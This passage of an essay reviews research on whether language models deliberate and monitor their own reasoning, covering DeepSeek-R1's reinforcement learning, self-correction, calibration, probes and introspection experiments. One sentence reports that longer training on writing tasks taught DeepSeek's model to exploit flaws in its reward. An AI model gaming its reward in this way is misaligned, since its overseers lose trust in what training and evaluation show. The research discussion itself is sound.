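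Learned halting is a more serious candidate for self-monitoring. After each loop, Ouro's exit gate, a small component, uses the current state to compute a probability of stopping. Zhu and colleagues trained it on whether another loop had reduced the model's prediction error by a worthwhile amount. That error is unknown when the model is in use, so the gate has to estimate from the state alone whether another loop will help. This minimally meets Nelson and Narens's definition, because information about the work flows to a part that continues or ends it, and a different estimate would have changed what happened next.

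Zhu and colleagues' figures also allow a rough version of the random-verdict test for deflation. The smaller Ouro scored 60.4 per cent on MMLU with two loops and 66.7 per cent with three, so choosing between them by coin toss for each question would average 2.5 loops and score about 63.6 per cent. The trained gate scored about 66 per cent with the same average number of loops. The gate's estimates therefore add only two or three points beyond the effect of computation. Stopping when the state settles scored within one or two points of the gate, so a crude measure of change captures part of that benefit.

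The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model also learn when to stop, through reinforcement learning. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller relative that instead stops at random during training, with a 10 per cent chance after each round, so this kind of loop can be trained without basing the decision to stop on progress. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) found a promising signal for stopping in a small network of the kind that Kohli and colleagues trained. The right answer appears abruptly, after one loop for the easiest questions and four for chains of ten facts, and almost always stays. He did not test whether the network could use that moment to stop.

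Ouro's gate is evidence against a separate monitor, since both the gate and the computation it monitors are inside the trained model. But the gate can only stop the computation or let it continue. It cannot find a mistake and send the network back to fix it, and Liang and colleagues report that errors in their looped networks tended to persist and compound because the networks did little to correct themselves. Kavuncu and Hafez's shrinking stream removes small errors by arithmetic, without any part of the network assessing anything. When they damaged the state enough to flip some cells, about half of the runs resumed applying Rule 30 correctly, but to the wrong row.

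## Deliberation learned as a chain of thought

Looped networks remain rare, but developers have trained reasoning models on a large scale, and these get their extra serial steps from the ordinary generation loop. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. They started from a base model, meaning one that had only learned to predict text, with 671 billion parameters. They turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero without showing it a single worked solution. The procedure for each question was:

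1. The model writes 16 separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
2. A program checks each answer against the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A smaller program checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the right format.
3. The training code compares each chain's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other chains for that question:

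$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. It then adjusts the weights to make chains with a positive $A_i$ more likely and chains with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each correct chain gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its chain gets about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

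After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its chains of thought had also become much longer. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of a chain at step 8,200, so the extra room may explain some of that surge.

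A short invented chain of thought illustrates the effect such words can have. The task is to make 38 from 3, 5, 6 and 8, using each number once.

| What the model writes | What the step does |
|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, so I need to take away 10 using 3 and 5. | Sets a subgoal |
| 3 + 5 = 8, 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 15. None of these is 10. | Checks the options |
| That won't work. Try 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 2 to take away. | Backtracks |
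| 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so 5 × 8 − 6 ÷ 3 = 38. | Reaches an answer |
| Check: 40 − 2 = 38, and each number appears once. | Checks the answer |

The reward depends only on the final expression, so training strengthens every line of this chain equally, including the false start. If chains with backtracking reach correct answers more often than chains without it, training on many questions makes backtracking more common, without anyone having to tell the model to check its work. A separate test is needed to find out whether the checks in real chains correct errors.

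### What the base model brings

This procedure can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on number puzzles like the one above. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama.

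The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that included backtracking before repeating the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the same behaviours. Examples of equal length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, which counts against the crudest deflationary explanation, that Llama improved merely because it wrote more. But placeholder tokens hold no partial results, and every set of examples that helped included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show how well Llama would have done with step-by-step solutions that never revised anything.

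Late in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. Counting reflective words can therefore underestimate how much a model checks its work, as well as overestimate it.

DeepSeek's base model may also have had a head start, because its training text included many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. To address this, Guo and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates the first public reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce a substantial gain without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

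### Creating skills or selecting them

Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that rarely solves a problem on a single attempt can still score well when $k$ is large.

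The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. After training, the models found good solutions more often on some problems but no longer found rare solutions to others.

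One objection is that with enough attempts, a base model can guess an answer after faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a 2025 reply, therefore counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage sound reasoning. Guessing probably explains some of the results in mathematics. But Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains for 25 of the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

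*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit to questions on which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in 85 per cent of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. Cai and colleagues then added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, and repeated this over three rounds of training. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. The limit that Yue and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit on what the network can learn, although these models needed the teacher's solutions to get past it.

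Experiments on combining skills have produced mixed results. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that if a model has first learned the component skills, reinforcement learning on tasks that combine them produces a performance gain that the earlier model can't match even with 512 attempts, which is hard to describe as mere selection. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on number puzzles could solve larger ones, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from training.

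But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on multi-part problems only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) started with a model that had learned only single-step programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved at most 1 per cent of two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that required a new kind of strategy.

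Much of this conflict disappears if reinforcement learning can extend combinations of skills that a model already produces occasionally, but rarely discovers new ones. The choice of training tasks matters too, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising skills separately was not enough to learn to combine them. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

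### Learning when to check

If the base model already has most of the skills, training may mainly teach it when to use them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this with hybrids of a base model and the reasoning model trained from it. The base model wrote the text. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, a classifier used the reasoning model's internal state to identify a type of step, such as checking a result. The researchers then added a vector to the base model's residual stream to push it towards that type of step.

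For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the difference in accuracy between the base and reasoning models while steering only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. The largest base model scored 69.5 per cent on school arithmetic problems, its hybrid 95.5 and the reasoning model 97.2. On harder competition problems, the three scored 61.1, 81.8 and 95.8 per cent. Choosing the type of step at random cut the recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent in the two pairs of models tested this way, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse.

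For models trained to imitate a stronger model's chains, the hybrids recovered only 11 per cent. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that such imitation, called distillation, did expand what a model could solve given many attempts. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may also simply have failed to capture those models' skills.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The hybrid needs the reasoning model running alongside it to decide where to steer, and its vectors were trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. A base model can carry out many of the steps when prompted at the right moment, but it doesn't reliably identify that moment itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) indirectly supports this account. Self-correction appeared in 21 to 55 per cent of reasoning models' responses and 3 to 15 per cent of comparison models' responses,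 while the two groups planned about equally often on text benchmarks.

### The same model with and without thinking

Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. Comparing the two modes is cleaner than comparing a reasoning model with a different model. However, *Thinking Inertia* (2026) documents that models often continue reasoning in the visible answer after thinking is turned off, so a small difference between the modes may understate the value of written reasoning.

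*The Economics of AI Reasoning*, a page by the AI hardware seller Cerebras, reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 10 per cent from no reasoning to low effort, and about another 10 per cent from low to the highest effort. But more reasoning doesn't always help. The commentator Dubach cites results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Opus 5 scored about 63 at both of its top two settings, although the higher one took roughly 87 more hours over the whole test.

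Written reasoning seems to contribute much more over several generations of models. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to it. The length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning has doubled about every 182 days, roughly twice as fast as the length of tasks they can complete without it. This ratio is only rough because the two trends come from different sets of tasks.

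*Counting on Thinking* (2026) shows one way thinking helps. Seven models saw a sequence of letters and had to report which of two letters appeared more often. Without thinking, they gave most weight to the end of the sequence and did poorly. With thinking, they weighted all positions almost equally, as counting requires. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' hidden states and found that the models planned only a short way ahead, so the chain does more than write down a plan already completed internally.

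Chains of thought help much more on some tasks than on others. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* reviewed more than 100 papers from the period when researchers used prompts to elicit chains of thought, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared both modes on instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly 100 words. Thinking lowered the overall score of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points, but its effects on particular kinds of instruction were larger and went in both directions. Success rose by 5.3 points on instructions that required counting or coordinating the whole answer, and fell by 8.5 points on instructions about exact form, where one stray punctuation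 mark can cause failure. Much of that fall seems to come from changes in the length of the final answers, since it shrank to about two points among answers of similar length. In another model family, Hunyuan, three of four models improved overall with thinking, and the fourth did not change.

Thinking can also lower scores on tasks about individual characters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), with one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Thinking made no difference to Gemma4-31B's score. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of understanding people in persuasive conversations, thinking slightly lowered scores on questions about beliefs, which speakers often state outright. It helped more where the text was ambiguous. *BrainBench* (2026) describes cases in which a model first answered a simple physics question correctly, but further deliberation led it to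 abandon that answer.

Thinking can also fail to correct a weakness, even though a longer chain gives a model more chances to detect an error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that impossible statistics influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B almost as much as valid ones, whether or not thinking was on.

### One long chain or many short ones

Thinking uses more computation, so a fair test has to give a model that doesn't think the same amount in another form. The simplest way is to sample many answers and take a majority vote. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, on competition problems from 2024. GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent of them with about 711 tokens per problem, while the final version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8 per cent with about 8,800. Voting over 16 answers from GPT-4o used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved its score. On AIME 2024,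 even 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, compared with R1's 79.8.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of thinking because the models differ, but it does show that repeated sampling is a poor substitute for a better chain of thought when most attempts end in the wrong answer. Sampling becomes more useful once a model reasons well. A vote over several of R1's chains raised its AIME score to 86.7 per cent.

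Experiments that compare sequential and parallel sampling on the same model have produced conflicting results. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave a Qwen3 model without a thinking mode the same number of tokens either to refine one answer repeatedly or to produce independent answers for a vote. Refinement won by 6.6 to 8.9 points on graduate-level science questions. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts with a vote beat attempts made one after another on AIME 2025, for two open reasoning models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

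The different tasks may account for some of this. More likely, a reasoning model has already tried alternatives and revised its work within each attempt, so further attempts in sequence add less. Seeing an earlier wrong answer may also steer it towards the same mistake, a risk that independent attempts avoid. If this is right, serial steps at first help more than equal computation in parallel, but this advantage eventually disappears. Neither experiment shows that the gain from refinement came from the model's assessments, because refinement also adds serial computation.

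### Confirmation or refutation

Supporters of the component hypothesis can reasonably count these results as evidence for their view. They said that a language model needed a cycle of proposing, checking and revising, and models improved greatly once they had one. The results support weak dependence in practice, because at any given time models can do many tasks with a chain of thought that they cannot do without one.

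Yet the training added no new component. The generation loop that made the difference already existed, and the same weights propose, check and revise each step. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka considers even the tags that separate the reasoning from the answer cosmetic, and expects that a model trained without them would reason about as well. DeepSeek did try adding a second model that scored each reasoning step, and a tree search guided by a network that estimated how promising each partial answer was. Neither worked well enough in large-scale training to keep, though Guo and colleagues caution that others might succeed with them.

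Both readings can be right because they concern different claims. A model's need for a loop is evidence for dependence, but its learning to run that loop with the same weights is evidence against separateness. In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, a controller outside the base model determines when to check or change course, and this recovers most of the benefit of training. Reinforcement learning puts much the same control inside the weights, so an outside controller can do this job but is not required.

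Someone who thinks deliberation needs a separate component could reply that the training relied on an outside checker. Kambhampati wanted a sound critic to examine every plan, and DeepSeek's answer-checking program is a simple critic of that kind. But the finished model solves new problems without it. The reply is stronger for tasks with no reliable checker, such as writing. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning only briefly for these because longer training taught the model to exploit flaws in the reward, although an outside critic would have the same flaws.

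## Whether models monitor and correct their own thinking

A phrase such as "wait, let me check" does little by itself to prove that a model is monitoring or correcting its work, so researchers have looked for other signs. There is good evidence that models carry information about whether their work is right. The evidence that they act on this information is mixed, and the evidence that they do so well is weaker still.

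### Confidence and accuracy

The oldest tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish calibration from sensitivity. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 75 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent of the time. It is sensitive if right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity is

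$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gets three-quarters of its answers right and reports 75 per cent confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5, and its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check again. Control therefore depends more on sensitivity than on calibration.

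The best-known early result comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, asked it in a separate prompt whether that answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Larger models judged their answers better, and models did better still when the prompt included several other answers they had sampled. But later training can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the pretrained model's confidence differed from its accuracy on a multiple-choice test by an average of 0.7 percentage points. After the training that turned the model into a chatbot, the gap was 7.4 points.

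Token probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model states in words. Psychologists have a ratio that shows how much information confidence loses:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

$d'$ measures how well someone tells the options in a task apart, and meta-$d'$ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A meta-$d'$/$d'$ ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* cites ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence, though these come from different studies and models. Some of the loss in stated confidence occurs because models use few of the available ratings. In tests of models including GPT-5.2, more than 75 per cent of confidence ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell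 on three values, and a scale of 0 to 20 worked better.

Steyvers and Peters report that people and language models both tend to be overconfident on the same tasks, and that their confidence can be about equally good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A larger difference is that people adjust their confidence after seeing how well they did, while models in experiments by Cash and colleagues struggled to do so. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is a failure of monitoring as well as expression.

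Training can improve sensitivity, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.57 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on questions from the same test raised it to 0.72, while fine-tuning on school arithmetic or trivia raised it only to 0.59. Fine-tuning on a mixture of all three raised the AUC on medical questions from 0.67 to 0.75, but on legal questions only from 0.55 to 0.58. The models seem to have learned more about which questions of a familiar kind they get wrong than about how to recognise errors in general.

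### Reading and planting internal states

A model's confidence may be a poor guide to the information its network contains. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the chains of thought of six open reasoning models into passages at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and labelled the answer in each passage right or wrong. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the last layer's vector at the end of the passage.

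In a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters that was trained on long chains of thought, the probe reached an AUC of 0.84 on competition mathematics. The signal was much weaker in the ordinary version, which lacked this training. A tenth of the way through a passage, a probe could already predict with 65 per cent accuracy whether the answer would be right, compared with 79 per cent at best. This early signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is, rather than detection of a mistake. The probes also had limited success on new kinds of task, and one trained on school arithmetic reached an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

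A probe can show that a network's hidden states contain information without showing that the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the reasoning once it assigned high confidence to an answer, which cut token use by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. The models had therefore often kept reasoning after their hidden states indicated that they could stop. They might still have used the same signal in other ways, such as choosing between candidate answers at the end.

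Researchers can also plant a state in a model and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic computed a vector for a concept, for example by subtracting a model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on the same text in capitals. He added the vector to the model's residual stream while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported an injection when there was none. In successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

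In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Its judgement depended partly on an earlier internal state, not only on how well the word fitted the text. This is good evidence that some self-monitoring exists, but it is unreliable, because the model misses four out of five injections even under the best conditions.

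Ji-An and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, in which a person sees a score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. They showed each model a series of sentences with scores computed from its own activations. The model then had to predict the score of a new sentence or shift its activations to raise or lower the score. According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, models of up to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance at reporting their activations, and could control them in some settings. They could report or control only a small part of their internal activity, and did better with more examples and when the score was based on a direction in their activations that had a clear meaning. Because clear meaning helped, the reporting results may have a simpler explanation. A model might predict a score from the sentence's meaning without any access to its own activations.

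Newer models may have better access to how they make decisions. In an experiment by Cash and Oppenheimer, GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision, whereas GPT-4o was not.

### Deciding whether to answer

A model's reports about its internal states do not show that it can act on those states. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult test. In one of his games, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it had seen. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman found that some recent models used their own confidence this way, but only to a limited extent and not in every setting.

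Declining to answer is a more practical form of control. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests it with questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average. Some models expressed uncertainty in their chain of thought and then gave a confident final answer. In those cases the uncertainty did not control the response, even though it was written in the model's own context as well as present in the network.

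The reward used to train reasoning models suggests why. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing always pays. If training also subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, a guess is worth making only when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

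If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right, $p$, is above 50 per cent. If the penalty is 3, $p$ should be above 75 per cent. To follow this policy, the model needs a sensitive estimate of $p$, and Zhang and colleagues' probes suggest that one is at least partly available. Models may therefore abstain poorly because of what developers reward, rather than because they lack a component.

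### Revising an answer

Intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without new outside information, is a harder test because the model has to find the error and then produce a better answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked a model to solve a problem, review its answer for mistakes, and then improve it. On school arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of revision and 89.0 after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

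Huang and colleagues also found support for the deflationary view. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, they scored about 83 per cent. A majority vote over the same number of independent answers scored about 88 per cent, so the critiques gave no benefit beyond that of sampling more answers.

Training can change this. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts. Simply fine-tuning a model on examples of successful corrections tends to fail, because the model can learn to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe begins by training the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's behaviour. It then trains both, with a bonus when the second attempt improves on the first. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, the results were:

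| Share of all problems (%) | Original model | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| Second attempt right | 41.4 | 64.4 |
| Wrong answer became right | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Right answer became wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 |

The trained model gained 4.4 points from revising its answers, whereas the original had lost 11.2. Almost all the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, as the trained model corrected hardly any more errors than the original. It still showed a kind of control, since it corrected about one in seven of its wrong answers and changed only about one in 43 of its right answers to wrong ones.

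Reasoning models revise their work as they reason, without being asked to, but much of this revision leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of these models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to find every point in a chain of thought where a possible answer appeared, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections kept the previous answer or replaced it with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

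Reflection is more useful than these figures suggest. When most first answers are right, most checks should confirm them. If 80 per cent of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3 points removes about one error in seven. The method also doesn't count corrections made before the first complete answer, such as abandoning 6 × 8 in the puzzle of making 38. Even so, the models used their effort badly, reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones.

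Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two ordinary models on chains of thought with between one and six candidate answers, using the same number of training tokens each time. The models trained on chains with six answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for 0.3. Training on examples full of checking can thus make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at checking. Gandhi and colleagues found that examples of backtracking helped Llama learn to reason, but that benefit, too, may not have come from catching errors.

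*Double-Checker* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models with long chains of thought often write uninformative critiques and repeat the same mistake. Fine-tuning on a modest number of useful critiques, together with rounds of critique and revision, produced large gains on difficult mathematics. This suggests that models can learn to criticize their own work, but that ordinary reasoning training does not reliably teach them to do so.

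Prompting is a less dependable way to get models to monitor themselves. In *Think2*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) told two 8-billion-parameter models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work in separate phases. On school arithmetic, the prompt lowered the score of Llama-3, which is not a reasoning model, from 80.7 to 69.6 per cent. It left Qwen-3, a reasoning model, at about 92 per cent. On a test of finding and fixing errors, the prompt raised Llama-3's score from 52.9 to 68.1 per cent, but a plain request to think step by step raised it to 75.0 per cent.

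Elenjical and colleagues also report that the phased prompt tripled the rate at which Qwen successfully corrected its own answers, from 16.3% to 50.0%, as judged by human raters. The published error rates imply that these percentages represent roughly 7 of 43 errors and 12 of 24. With numbers that small, the improvement is only a promising hint, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models that people now use.

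### People and models thinking aloud

Accuracy before and after revision can't show whether a model manages its thinking the way a person does. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the two directly. They collected transcripts of people thinking aloud, 1,346 of them in the revised version of the paper, and chains of thought from 18 models. They labelled each for 28 elements of reasoning, five of which they call metacognitive controls. Their running example is a child building a LEGO spaceship:

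| Control | A question the child might ask |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Do I know what a spaceship looks like? |
| Context awareness | Am I playing alone, with a friend or against the clock? |
| Strategy selection | Should I plan the whole ship or start building and see? |
| Goal management | Should I leave the wings, now that I've found a piece for the windscreen? |
| Evaluation | Is this coming together, or is my approach too slow? |

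They treat verification, such as testing whether two bricks hold together, as a separate operation because it checks a single step rather than overall progress.

After adjusting for length, Kargupta and colleagues found that 25 of the 28 elements, including strategy selection, goal management and evaluation, were more common in the models' reasoning chains than in the human transcripts. People led by 21.6 per cent in context awareness and 7.5 per cent in self-awareness. Part of the models' lead may be an artefact, since people leave practised steps unsaid when they talk through a problem.

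Models and people differed most clearly in when they used these controls. The models verified and evaluated their work much less on problems with no fixed procedure or checkable answer, such as dilemmas, than on well-defined problems. People did so about as often on both, and paid more attention to their goals and limits when the problem was vague. The models seem to have learned to check their work on the kinds of problems where a program could check it during training, whereas people pay more attention to their own thinking when they are unsure.

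More metacognition does not always mean better reasoning, though. People spent 25 per cent of their reasoning on metacognitive controls when they got the answer wrong and 17 per cent when they got it right, partly because people who were struggling said they were bad at that type of problem. The labels are also broad. In one problem, about a friend who is slow to reply to texts, a person said that prompt replies mattered to them. The annotators counted this as self-awareness, although it shows knowledge of one's feelings rather than monitoring of one's reasoning.

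Kargupta and colleagues next asked whether prompting could help models organise their reasoning better. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of reasoning elements most strongly associated with success. Successful chains began by picking out the relevant details, while typical chains began constructing a solution at once. They had another model turn each successful sequence into instructions, which they gave to 15 open models. Each model received 50 problems of each type, half of which it had previously got right.

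The instructions raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 5.3 points, from 59.0 to 64.3 per cent. They made almost no difference to the middle five (+1.0 points) and lowered the accuracy of the weakest five by 3.6 points. The strongest models gained most on dilemmas (+18.8 points) but lost 4.0 points on logic problems. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that capable models have useful elements of reasoning that they do not use without being told to. That seems right, but most of the elements in the successful sequences were not metacognitive. Goal management was the only metacognitive element among the five that people and models had in common.

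According to a broader argument from 2026, missing metacognitive skills explain much of why language models can seem brilliant in one setting and incompetent in another. People learn many small habits, such as double-checking a surprising result or asking whether a question deserves more effort. With practice these become automatic, so people rarely notice them or write them down. Almost any text shows grammar, but less of it shows reasoning, and even less shows how people manage their reasoning, so a model would learn that last. The brain also has circuits that register conflict and errors and learn to halt an unpromising action. On this view, the signals that Zhang and colleagues found are similar, but models have not learned to stop and reconsider when they should.

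The argument fits the poor abstention and the pointless rechecking. But its direct comparison between people and models rests on a single study of open models, by Kargupta and colleagues, whose results have since become less stark. The first version reported strong self-awareness in 49 per cent of human transcripts and 19 per cent of the models' chains, from a small hand-labelled sample. The difference is much smaller in the larger dataset, and models now lead on most of the controls. The study still finds that models monitor themselves less when nobody can easily check the answer. Simpler explanations, such as missing knowledge or the lack of a lasting memory, could also explain the same errors.

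Even a large gap in a model's metacognitive skill would not show that it needs a separate component. Meta-R1, one of the designs covered in *Metacognition in LLMs*, adds a second process that plans, monitors and stops a reasoning model, and it improved both accuracy and efficiency. SCoRe made revision useful without a second process, though many errors remained that a better monitor could catch.

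## The argument from unconscious processing in humans

Another argument for adding a loop to a language model starts from what people can and cannot do without awareness. It relies on the claim of analogy, that a single pass corresponds to unconscious processing in people. Written out in steps, it is:

1. Most human processing is unconscious, fast and parallel.
2. Flexible reasoning in several steps, and monitoring one's own thinking, require conscious access.
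3. A single pass through a language model resembles the unconscious part of human processing.
4. A language model therefore needs an added stage to reason flexibly.

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) make most of this argument in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* They thought that the neural networks of the day mostly did what the human brain does unconsciously, and that engineers could go further by borrowing the architecture behind conscious thought. They had in mind feedforward networks, which send information through their layers once, as a transformer does in a single pass. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information*, propose using an architecture like the one behind conscious thought for machine reasoning, because people seem to need conscious control to carry out several operations in a row.

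### The global workspace

The architecture comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who in 1988 described the brain as a collection of specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, that work largely independently. A global workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all the processors, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or plan around it. According to the theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed this into the global neuronal workspace theory, in which neurons with long fibres, especially common in the frontal and parietal lobes, broadcast the information.

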